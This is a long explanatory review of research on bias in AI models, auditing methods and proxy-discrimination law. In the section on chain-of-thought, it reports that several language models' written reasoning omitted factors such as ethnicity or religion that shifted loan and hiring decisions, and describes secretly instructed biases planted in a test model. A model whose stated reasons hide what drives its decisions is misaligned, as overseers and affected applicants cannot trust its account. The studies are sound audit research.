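If a bias depended on a few connections, a developer could cut them and leave the rest of the model alone. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, looked for such connections in two sizes of GPT-2 and in Llama 2. They gave the models openings such as "Afghan people are so" and measured how much probability went to positive or negative next words. They then replaced the nationality with a meaningless "Abc" or with one that attracted no clear bias. For each connection between parts of the network, called an edge, they estimated

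importance = | bias with this edge's signal taken from the altered prompt − original bias |

Testing millions of edges one at a time would take too long, so a gradient-based method estimates all their scores from a few runs.

The important edges clustered in certain layers, but which edges mattered depended heavily on wording. Adding "As expected," to the start of the sentence barely changed its meaning, yet the top edges for nationality hardly overlapped with the original ones. The edges for gender were more stable. Further training also changed the top edges, even when the training text was Shakespeare.

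Cutting the edges had mixed results. In the smaller GPT-2, it reduced one measure of nationality bias by 36%, but the model got 23% worse at judging whether sentences were grammatical. In Llama 2, one version of the test showed a 35% reduction with almost no loss of performance. In the larger GPT-2, the bias rose by 9% in one test.

*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, October 2026) applied the same technique to a broader bias, the tendency to continue sentences about "we" more positively than matching sentences about "they". It tested the same three models and Llama 3, using 660 prompts about identities such as religion, race, politics and profession.

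Their scores suggested a very concentrated bias. In Llama 2, the top 1% of edges accounted for more than 70% of it. But these scores are estimates. When Prama and colleagues replaced the signals on the top 1% of edges and measured the bias itself, the reductions were smaller:

| | Top-scoring edges | Same number of random edges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3% | 2% |
| GPT-2 Large | 15% | 6% |
| Llama 2 | 26% | 6% |
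| Llama 3 | 36% | 10% |

The top-scoring edges clearly matter more than random ones, at least in the larger models. Most of the bias nevertheless survived their replacement.

The location was no more stable than in the earlier study. After training on Shakespeare, only 2% of Llama 2's top edges for positive statements about "we" were still among the top edges, compared with 92% in GPT-2 Small. A map of a biased circuit may therefore be out of date as soon as the developer updates the model.

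Replacing the top edges also made the models worse at grammar, common sense and predicting ordinary text. Prama and colleagues conclude that the bias is entangled with general language ability. This is plausible, but replacing random edges also did damage, so some of the harm probably comes from the method being crude. Prama and colleagues present the method as a way to test causes and do not recommend it for fixing models.

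### Recognising a group without stereotyping it

A translator needs to recognise that a name is a woman's to choose the right pronoun, but it can do this without assuming that a nurse is a woman. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) asked whether one can remove the stereotype and keep the recognition. They tested recognition by having Gemma 2 9B match 400 names to races and genders, and stereotyping by having it match 41 professions to the same groups. Their bias score measured how far the answers were from an even spread of each profession across the groups. Random answers would do well on that score, so the name test was an essential check that the model could still recognise the groups.

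One method removed latents that had a large effect on the answer, and the other removed latents that were active when a group was present. For race, removing the latents that most affected answers about names cut stereotyping by 34% and lowered accuracy on names by only 2%. For gender, the same approach cut stereotyping by 6% and slightly improved accuracy on names. Removing latents that were active alongside race in the profession task worked much worse, lowering accuracy on names by 14.5% and barely reducing the bias.

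A latent that tracks a group closely may be the wrong one to remove. The latents with the most effect on answers mostly responded to formal, technical or academic language rather than to words about race or gender. Shan and Mueller think these latents serve as proxies for competence.

The approach also had side effects, and no single method worked best for every kind of bias. Answers about engineers and software developers became more even between races, but those about janitors and carpenters became less even. When the model had to say what education each job requires, removing the latents with the most effect raised bias by 75.5%, because the model defaulted to "bachelor's degree" for many jobs. The other way of choosing latents cut that bias by about 31% but made racial stereotyping 3% worse.

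### Removing neurons that push both ways

In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) tried a method that takes less compute and needs no sparse autoencoder. They gave small language models pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "Christian" and "Muslim", and looked for the neurons whose activations differed most between the two. Then they zeroed out up to 40 of those neurons.

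The models' general abilities barely declined. Llama 3.2 1B has about 131,000 such neurons, and removing 5 to 20 of them preserved an average of 99.5% of its original scores on five tests. Martra and colleagues take this as evidence that bias and ability depend on separable circuits, which seems to contradict Prama and colleagues. But removing 20 neurons at random might well do no harm either, so the result does not show that the circuits are separate.

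Removing neurons had an erratic effect on bias. A standard test measures how far a model relies on a stereotype when a short text doesn't answer the question. Removing five neurons linked to religion lowered the smaller model's bias score from 5.3% to 3.7%, but removing 40 raised it to 6.7%. In the 3B version, removing 20 neurons lowered the score from 6.0% to 1.5%. On questions that the text did answer, the same change moved the score from 3.8% to −1.7%, so the model's answers now tended to go against the stereotype.

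This happened because the method measures the size of a neuron's reaction and ignores its sign. If one neuron reacts by +3 to a change of religion and another by −3, both score 3, although one may strengthen a stereotype while the other suppresses it. In one experiment, the model continued a story about a police officer approaching a Black man by having the officer threaten to shoot him. With five neurons removed, the officer wanted to search him instead. The edit seemed to work on that story, but when the edited model continued a story about a Latino family moving into a neighbourhood, the neighbours "started to hate them", which they had not done before.

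### Fairness that did not carry over to new hospitals

Even a successful correction may depend on where the data came from. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* tested this by training 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston. Some had ordinary training, and others had training designed to stop them from using age, race or sex as a shortcut to a diagnosis. One such method was adversarial debiasing, applied here to the network's activations instead of its predictions.

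The corrections worked in Boston. The rate at which ordinary networks missed enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The best corrected networks closed this gap and diagnosed about as well overall as the ordinary ones.

The researchers then ran the networks on X-rays from other places, including California, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that diagnosed well in Boston also did so elsewhere, but fairness carried over less reliably. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the link was positive but weak.

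For example, a network trained on Californian X-rays wrongly classified ill patients as healthy equally often in both sexes when it was tested in California. In Boston, this error became 3.9 percentage points more common among women but only 0.8 points more common among men, a gap that was not visible in the Californian results.

When only the Boston data were available, choosing the network whose activations contained the least information about patients' groups led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial debiasing also gave the smallest average gaps elsewhere. Across networks trained with different settings, those that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 in the cases reported. The X-ray studies described earlier found a weaker link, since subtracting the linear signal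 for race hardly changed the gap. The results are compatible, because whatever makes a network encode race strongly may also make it unfair in ways that subtracting the signal later does not undo.

### When the attribute is relevant

All these methods assume that the model should not use the attribute. In hiring, Karvonen and Marks could aim for a gap of zero because the candidates had identical CVs. But in medicine, the same measurement can mean different things in different patients.

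Suppose a scan measurement is 10 in healthy men and 12 in men with a disease, but 12 in healthy women and 14 in women with the disease. A model with access to the patient's sex can diagnose everyone correctly. If that information is erased, the model can't distinguish an ill man from a healthy woman when the reading is 12, so it will either miss every ill man or wrongly flag every healthy woman. Erasing sex therefore makes the model worse for one sex and creates a gap in error rates that did not exist before.

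*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues that forcing a model to represent all groups alike is likely to harm its performance for every group and does not guarantee that patients with similar bodies get similar treatment. It adds that encoding group membership can sometimes help, if it keeps a model from inheriting biases in the categories that doctors use. The paper therefore rejects the idea that encoding group membership is itself unfair, but it accepts that a model that does this could discriminate and needs testing on each group.

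The larger imaging study found drawbacks of this kind. Among networks that judged whether an X-ray was normal, those with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration, so the same score was less likely to mean the same risk in each group. The study suggests that a model should rely on an attribute only as much as the attribute affects the disease. Sex directly affects the risk of breast cancer, but race may affect a disease only indirectly, for instance through poverty, and the strength of that link can differ between cities or change over time. To set the right amount of reliance, a hospital would have to know how strong the link is among its own patients, and the network's activations do not contain that information.

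## What do tests of a model's behaviour find that inspection misses?

American hospitals and insurers use commercial software to decide which patients with complex illnesses should get extra help, such as a dedicated nurse or more appointments. By industry estimates, these tools assess about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the largest, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for extra help. At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Reading the tool's formula would not have revealed this, because the problem was what the formula predicted.

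### A formula that predicts the wrong thing

The tool predicted the cost of a patient's care, and the hospital used the prediction as a measure of need. Sicker patients usually cost more. But Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally ill white patients. In the hospital's records, Black patients had 58% more active illnesses on average than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more.

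Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the hospital spends $10,000 a year on one and only $7,000 on the other, because the second finds it harder to see a doctor. A model that predicts costs perfectly will give the second patient a lower score. Someone who read the model's formula would find sensible inputs, with weights that are correct for predicting cost.

Some tests of the tool's outputs would have missed the bias too. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those the tool selected, so a comparison of selection rates would have suggested that it favoured them. Checking the tool's predictions against actual costs would have repeated the original mistake. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. They calculated that correcting it would raise the Black share of selected patients to 46.5%.

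Obermeyer and colleagues point out that outside researchers can often document a disparity but struggle to explain it. Obermeyer's team could explain this one because they knew what the tool was built to predict and had its inputs and the patients' later health records. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) use the case to argue that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it begins after an institution has chosen the model's target. They want audits to record who chose the target and what alternatives they considered.

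### Do a language model's stated reasons reveal its biases?

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Anyone can read this text, so it would be the easiest form of inspection if it were reliable. One reason to doubt it is that in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, the explanations never mentioned the race or gender that had changed a decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automatic search for such omissions that does not need a list of characteristics to test.

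"Bias" here means any factor that systematically shifts a model's decisions, whether or not the shift is unfair. A lender's preference for applicants with higher incomes is a bias in this sense, although few people would object to it.

The search starts with 30 varied applications. A language model reads them, without seeing any decisions, and proposes factors that might influence the outcome, such as the applicant's gender or the tone of the writing. For each factor, another language model edits each application into two versions, one with more of the factor and one with less of it or with its opposite. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.

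The search then focuses on pairs where the two decisions differ. If the reasoning cites the factor as grounds for the decision in more than 30% of these pairs, the search drops that factor, because its role is already fairly visible in the reasoning. Repeating a fact from the application does not count as citing it.

To decide whether the remaining factors have a real effect, Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes/no results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model judges 2,000 loan applications in a formal and a casual version:

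| | Casual version approved | Casual version refused |
|---|---|---|
| Formal version approved | 1,100 | 130 |
| Formal version refused | 70 | 700 |

In 1,800 cases the tone made no difference. The other 200 decisions flipped, but language models' answers vary somewhat at random, so some would flip even if tone had no effect. Random flips should go in each direction about equally often. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even:

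(130 − 70)² / (130 + 70) = 18

Chance alone would produce a value this high about once in 45,000 tests. The effect is 60 extra approvals out of 2,000, or 3 percentage points.

Testing many factors makes false alarms more likely. With the usual threshold of 1 in 20, about five out of 100 irrelevant factors would appear to matter by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the threshold by the number of factors they test, so for 100 factors it becomes 1 in 2,000.

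### What the search found

They applied the search to seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The models decided whom to interview for a job, which loans to approve and which students to admit to a university. Each task had between 1,336 and 2,500 applications, and those for loans and university places were synthetic.

The search reported 52 effects that the models' reasoning mostly left out. They averaged 3.4 percentage points and ranged from 1.5 to 6. (Some overlap, since the search might test gender once by changing pronouns and again by changing first names.) Every effect of gender favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants, as in Karvonen and Marks's tests. These are some examples:

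| Factor the model favoured | Task and model | Effect on acceptance | Reasoning cited it when the decision flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority ethnicity | Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 points | 1.7% |
| Minority religion | Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 points | 12.4% |
| Being a woman | Admissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 points | 10.9% |
| Formal writing | Loans, Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 points | 2.4% |
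| Proficient English | Loans, Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 points | 1.0% |
| Speaking Spanish | Hiring, QwQ-32B | 4.0 points | 11.8% |

In the religion test, one sentence about the applicant's faith could change the outcome. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one version of an application because the applicant's debts were too high relative to income. It approved the other version, which had the same debts and income, because the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed this concern.

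In another pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model refused the loan, with the explanation that the income was implausible for a janitor and a sign of possible fraud. When the application described him as African American, the model approved the loan, with the explanation that the income was strong. Either explanation would look reasonable on its own. The decisions in a single pair could also differ by chance, so the evidence comes from the imbalance across well over a thousand pairs.

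Researchers testing for discrimination might not have thought to check whether the model used formal writing, English proficiency or knowledge of Spanish. Using these factors may or may not be wrong. Fluent English may be a proxy for national origin, which American lending law protects. Spanish could be useful in some jobs, though this job description did not ask for it.

A model may still be biased even if a test finds few hidden biases. The search found none in Grok 4.1 Fast in the admissions task, largely because the model discusses demographic factors so often that the search filtered them out. Grok mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions it sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour, while in lending it noted such facts and called them irrelevant. The software that checks the reasoning sometimes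 wrongly classified these dismissals as reasons for the decision, so it may have discarded real hidden effects.

Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the search on biases they had planted by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain factors, either openly or in secret. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly left out all 40 open ones. When they repeated the loan test five times on the smaller Gemma model, it found a gender effect every time and an effect of English proficiency four times.

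The sizes of the effects are less certain. A third of the 95% confidence intervals include zero, although every effect passed the stricter McNemar test. The intervals are probably too wide because the method used to calculate them is designed for separate groups and doesn't account for the pairing.

Newer models also respond to gender. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether and how much to invest in startups that differed only in the founder's name, pronouns and university. In September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and a recent Mistral model all offered women more money on average, by 0.15 to 0.54 standard deviations. But Facchini asked for one-line answers, so the study does not show whether the models' reasoning would reveal the preference.

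### What paired edits cannot test

A paired test works only if the edit changes one thing. When Arcuschin and colleagues had another language model check the edits, it rejected 235 of the 556 proposed factors, including about two-thirds of those for hiring. To test school prestige, for instance, the editing software replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college. A preference for the Harvard version could be a preference for the higher degree.

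Some factors are hard to test in isolation. To make a candidate look older, the software added jobs going back twenty years, which also made the candidate look more experienced. None of the age edits that the checker sampled was acceptable. This is a serious gap because age is a protected attribute. Inspection can do better here. In a points score like the one the Dutch student-finance agency used, anyone can see how many points a person gets for age.

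The search also tests only the factors that a language model proposes after reading 30 applications. It could easily miss a rare factor, such as membership of a small religious group that appears in a few applications out of thousands. People can add their own suggestions, but then the search depends on which factors occur to them.

Another limitation of McNemar's test is that it detects only an overall preference in one direction. At the masked bank described earlier, swapping white and Black zip codes would reverse every decision, but equally often in each direction, so the test would find no effect. The test could also miss the bias of a language model that preferred women as nurses and men as engineers if an auditor pooled the two jobs. Arcuschin and colleagues used only a software engineering job, so they could not check whether preferences reversed between jobs.

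### Hiring tools that look fair on average

Pooling data across jobs has hidden disparities in real hiring. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. Models then recommend applicants who play like an employer's current staff. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

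Someone reading one of these models would see weights on game results, with no obvious connection to race. The company also tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold in the American employment guidelines.

But those guidelines apply to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants, after a correction for the number of positions tested. These positions received about 26% of all applications from Black candidates. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and these received 15% of all applications from Asian candidates.

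Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained the pattern to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, with the example of a model that over-selects a group for warehouse jobs and under-selects it for finance jobs. Suppose 500 Black and 500 white candidates apply for each kind of job:

| Share recommended | Black | White | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 60% | 50% | 1.20 |
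| Finance jobs | 40% | 55% | 0.73 |
| All jobs | 50% | 52.5% | 0.95 |

An audit of the vendor as a whole would find almost no difference, even though the finance jobs clearly fail the test. An auditor needs only records for each job to find this failure, not access to the model's internals.

The study does not prove that any employer broke the law. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but Bommasani and colleagues could not tell how the employers used the recommendations or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, which excluded many positions from the analysis, so the true number of affected positions may be higher.

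The records also showed that, among people who applied for ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. This pattern could keep some people out of many jobs at once, and no audit of a single employer could find it.

### Results that expire

An audit describes a model at the time of the test, and companies that rent a language model do not control when it changes. Facchini ran the startup test three times over 13 months, making 248,400 calls to models from five providers. The first round, in September 2025, tested four models. A year later, their providers had retired two of them, and a hosting platform had withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used.

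The remaining model, GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name, but its overall pattern of preferences had changed by more than chance would explain. For example, its preference for founders from universities such as Harvard and Oxford fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, although the evidence for any single change is weaker than for the overall shift. Attending an elite university is not a protected attribute, but it gave Facchini a large effect to track. Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had altered the model or only the way it ran. A repeat five weeks later gave nearly the same results as the second round.

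When one model replaces another, a bias can shrink in one outcome and grow in another. With DeepSeek's 2025 model, funded founders from elite universities received about €30,000 more than other funded founders. With its 2026 successor, they received only about €9,000 more, but the gap in how often the two groups got any funding grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported an improvement.

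Facchini found that providers' stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where the policy could be compared with what happened, the provider had promised six months and gave three. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, which is longer than any of these periods. Facchini recommends that audits be repeated whenever the model changes and that providers identify the model version in every response.

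Inspection results can become outdated too. In the experiments on biased circuits described earlier, a little extra training changed which connections mattered. But an auditor who has a copy of the weights can check whether they have changed, and an organisation that runs an open model on its own computers decides when to update it.

### How much access do auditors need?

Many of these limits come from having to guess which inputs to try. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a model has too many possible inputs for auditors to understand it from its outputs alone. The choice of inputs also affects the result, and a developer who knows the tests could correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. With white-box access, auditors can search for failures more efficiently, examine parts of a system separately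 and trace a problem to its source.

Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access to information about how a developer built and used a system, such as its training data, documentation and internal test results. Without this information, an auditor who inspected the health tool's weights might find them perfectly suited to predicting costs and never ask whether cost was the right target.

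In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more moderately that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs. It points out that black-box tests work on any kind of model and show how the system actually behaves. They directly record decisions such as a refused loan application, while an explanation of the model's internals may be wrong.

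For bias in particular, the evidence for white-box access is stronger for explaining and repairing a problem than for discovering it. Arcuschin and colleagues found hidden preferences in seven models using only their inputs and outputs, while Karvonen and Marks had little success in predicting bias from the internals. The kind of access an auditor needs therefore depends on the question:

| Question | What the auditor needs |
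|---|---|
| Do decisions differ between groups? | Decisions for each job or product, and data on group membership |
| Do error rates differ between groups? | The same, plus data on what really happened to people |
| Does changing one fact change the decision? | The ability to submit edited inputs |
| Does the written reasoning leave out that fact? | The same, plus the full reasoning |
| Does the model encode or use an attribute internally, and where? | White-box access |
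| Does the model predict the right thing? | The training target, and independent data on the real goal |
| Does last year's audit still apply? | A record of the model's version, or a copy of its weights |

Developers have reason to worry that white-box access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis on a system without being able to copy its weights, or having them work in a secure facility under legal obligations like those for auditors in other industries.

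## When is the use of a proxy discrimination?

Suppose an auditor with full access to a lender's model shows that changing an applicant's postcode can change the decision, and that postcode is strongly associated with race. Under Datta and colleagues' method, a human judge would decide whether this use of postcodes is acceptable, but the method includes no standard for the judge to apply. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several standards, which lead to different conclusions about postcodes.

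### Why finding a proxy is not enough

Nearly every useful feature is at least weakly associated with some protected attribute, so Tschantz warns that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and challenge almost any of them. The strength of an association also depends on the population in which it is measured. He imagines a feature that has no association with the attribute worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in the state of Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. If a company sells a hiring tool worldwide but most of its customers are in Atlanta, it isn't obvious which population matters.

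Using an input that is strongly associated with a protected attribute such as race is not always proxy discrimination. The gene variant that causes sickle cell anaemia is more common in some racial groups than others, so a test for it is associated with race. But a model that uses the test to predict sickle cell anaemia is hardly using it as a stand-in for race. Tschantz concludes that anyone who tries to eliminate proxy discrimination as such must either give it an artificially narrow definition or forbid almost all classification.

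In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman (2025) thinks people confuse two questions. The first is the descriptive question of whether postcode has some particular relation to race. Several definitions of that relation fit the way people use the word "proxy," and she sees no way to choose between them. The second is whether we should treat a lender's decision based on postcode as if it were based on race. She argues that this is the question people care about. If the answer is yes, the lender needs a much stronger justification, but the decision isn't necessarily wrong.

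### Using a feature because it tracks race

One answer is that using a proxy is discrimination when somebody chooses it to target a protected group. American constitutional law takes this approach. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for state jobs at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted the preference "because of," not merely "in spite of," its effect on women.

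By this standard, a manager who picks postcodes to keep out Black applicants is discriminating by race, but a model that learns to use the same postcodes because they predict repayment is not, even if it rejects exactly the same people. Hellman points out that on this view machine learning would involve almost no proxies, because a model has no reasons of its own.

"Because" can also refer to causes. Hellman gives the example of Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a factor in hiring but unconsciously sees a Black candidate, Jamal, as less qualified than a white one. Race caused Jack's decision even though it was not his reason for it. Hellman counts this as discrimination, and on the same view a model can discriminate without anyone intending it to.

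A test that looks only at causes would count too many features as proxies. Race affects where people live and what they earn, so both postcode and income would qualify. Hellman therefore adds a second condition, based on why the law protects some attributes and not others. In her view, it protects race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds is especially likely to demean them. She argues that a feature should count as a proxy only if using it expresses something similarly demeaning.

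In Hellman's view, a hiring model that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, is using a proxy for sex, because excluding those graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women. She does not think a university uses a proxy for race when it favours applicants whose parents did not attend college, even if its purpose is to admit more Black and Latino students. Postcode in lending is an intermediate case, which she considers a plausible proxy for race because lenders' past exclusion of whole neighbourhoods has given it a racial meaning.

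Hellman sets out this view in the paper without defending it there. The view is hard to apply to the proxies that software finds. Most Americans know that Wellesley is a women's college, but nobody attaches a meaning to a weighted sum of 58 community statistics, like the one Yeom and colleagues found in their crime model, even though such a sum might track race better than any postcode.

The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson, whose account Hellman discusses, instead calls a feature a proxy if past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does. Postcode qualifies wherever discrimination shaped who lives where, but other apparent proxies do not. For example, American health insurers and some others are not allowed to use genetic information, so an insurer might use membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease instead. Membership seems clearly to be a proxy,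 but people join such groups for comfort and advice, which explains the link to the disease without any history of discrimination.

### When the feature adds nothing beyond race

The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz have proposed a statistical test that works well for the Facebook group. A feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with the protected attribute. Membership of the group meets this test because it doesn't help the insurer predict future claims once the insurer knows who has the gene.

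To apply this to postcodes, imagine two cities. In both, 80% of the people in the north belong to group A and 80% of the people in the south belong to group B. These are the shares of past borrowers who repaid their loans:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First city, north | 90% | 80% | 88% |
| First city, south | 90% | 80% | 82% |
| Second city, north | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Second city, south | 80% | 80% | 80% |

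In the first city, northerners repay more often than southerners only because more of them belong to group A. Within each group, postcode makes no difference to repayment, so by Prince and Schwarcz's test it is a proxy for group. In the second city, postcode makes as much difference within each group as it does overall, perhaps because wages are lower in the south, so by the same test it is not a proxy for group.

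But if the groups are the same size, a lender that refused all southerners would turn away 80% of group B and 20% of group A in either city. Hellman objects to the test for this reason. Real postcodes correlate with wealth and income as well as race, so they would usually pass the test, however many Black and Latino borrowers the lender excluded. Prince and Schwarcz can reply that the law on indirect discrimination still applies in the second city. They regard unintentional proxy discrimination as only one kind of disparate impact.

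An auditor can run the test by training a model with and without the protected attribute and comparing the weight on postcode, as in the earlier example of the loan clerks. Tschantz shows how this comparison can mislead. Suppose two features always have the same value and both predict the outcome. Ridge regression, a common method that discourages large weights, gives each a weight of 0.5 when it has both and a weight of 1 when it has only one. Each feature therefore looks like a proxy for the other, and only outside knowledge can settle which one is the proxy. Most real cities also fall between the two in the table, so adding race would reduce the weight on postcode without eliminating it. This makes Prince and Schwarcz's test a matter of degree, with no obvious cut-off.

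### Harm without enough justification

Under a third standard, the lender has to justify any rule that disadvantages a protected group, regardless of what postcode stands for. The justification can fail if a less harmful rule would serve the same purpose. This is roughly the law of indirect discrimination, or disparate impact.

In the second city, the lender could point out that 20% of southerners default, against 10% of northerners. A challenger could reply that each applicant's own income would predict repayment at least as well, without penalising well-paid people for living in the south. If the challenger is right, the lender would struggle to defend the postcode rule.

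In the first city, southerners default 18% of the time and northerners 12%, so the lender can still say that postcode helps to predict default. If accuracy is a sufficient justification, this standard permits the lender's use of postcode, even though it counts as discrimination under Prince and Schwarcz's test. Tschantz reports that American courts have come to accept almost anything that furthers a business's goals as a "business necessity," so most accurate models would pass. He also describes a proposal by the epidemiologist Daniel Westreich and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann to close this gap. An employer would lose its case unless it could explain why its model is not merely using some features as a stand-in for race, so being able to interpret the model would have legal value.

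### Direct discrimination in Britain and the EU

In European law, using some proxies counts as direct discrimination, which a company can rarely justify. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) sets out the clearest route to such a claim against an algorithm. The claimant must show that the feature is "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute and had a significant influence on the decision. The feature need not be the main cause of the decision, and nobody has to have intended to discriminate.

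British courts treat the use of a proxy as direct discrimination only if everyone it disadvantages belongs to the protected group, though some members of the group may be unaffected. In *James v Eastleigh*, a public swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men aged 60 to 64 lost out because of the difference, but this was still direct sex discrimination.

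The EU's Court of Justice has been somewhat more flexible. It has held that a workplace ban on large religious or political symbols may be direct discrimination, because some religions require conspicuous clothing such as headscarves. It held this even though a few people might wear large symbols for political reasons. But it has also held that country of birth is not inextricably linked to ethnic origin, since one cannot presume that each country has only one ethnic group.

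Postcode would almost certainly fail these tests. A lender that refuses southerners also refuses the members of group A who live in the south, and nobody lives in a postcode purely because of their race. The claimant would have to argue indirect discrimination instead.

Other features could meet the British test but look harmless in an ordinary search for proxies. In the example based on Sharma's work, the feature that the ten refused applicants shared had an association of just 0.03 with their group, but everyone it disadvantaged belonged to the group. Weerts and colleagues found the same problem in real data, the Adult census dataset. The "relationship" field's association with sex was only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 19,715 of the 19,716 people recorded as husbands were men, and all but three of the 2,331 recorded as wives were women.

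A perfect match is not enough to show an inextricable link, because it could be a coincidence. All 23 people in the same data who were born in Laos were Asian or Pacific Islander. Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would find such a link here, partly because the group is so small and partly because country of birth does not depend on race in the way that being a wife depends on sex. Courts often ask whether the person would have been treated better "but for" the protected attribute.

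Combinations of features may also qualify. If a boys' school began to admit girls in a certain year, attendance alone reveals little about a former pupil's sex, but a former pupil over a certain age must be male. A complex model could learn many such combinations without its developers noticing. Weerts and colleagues say it is not yet clear how complicated a combination the courts will accept.

If a proxy is linked closely enough to a protected trait, its accuracy does not justify using it. In 2011, the European Court of Justice ruled that insurers could not use gender to set premiums, even though it helps predict claims. A European insurer therefore could not defend using gender on the grounds that it predicts well, though an American lender in the first city might defend using postcode that way.

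### The American retreat from disparate impact

American federal agencies have moved towards the first standard, intention. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. For almost 50 years, the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had included an "effects test" for lending policies that look neutral. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed this test, effective July 21, 2026. The CFPB argued that the Act does not mention the effects of lenders' actions and that earlier regulators had relied only on records of what legislators intended.

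The CFPB had already changed its practice. It told Congress in the spring that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead, according to the law firm Venable's summary, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

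According to Cullen and Dykman's *CFPB Issues Final Rule Amending Regulation B*, the new official commentary on the credit rules still covers neutral criteria that work as proxies, but only those "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected characteristic. The Attorney General used the same words in a July 2025 memorandum that Hellman cites. Because this wording requires intention and covers advantages too, a lender that used postcodes to help Black borrowers could break the rule, while one whose algorithm excluded Black borrowers as a side effect would not.

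This leaves a gap when lenders discover a proxy in their own models. Under the reasoning in *Feeney*, a lender that learns its postcode rule excludes Black borrowers but keeps the rule because it is accurate is acting in spite of that effect, not because of it. Opponents of the change told the CFPB that disparate impact matters especially for automated and AI-driven credit models because intent is so hard to prove.

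The change does not cover all lending. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims in employment and, since 2015, under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. It has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them. Someone refused a mortgage because of their postcode can therefore still bring a federal disparate-impact claim, but under the CFPB's reading someone refused a credit card cannot.

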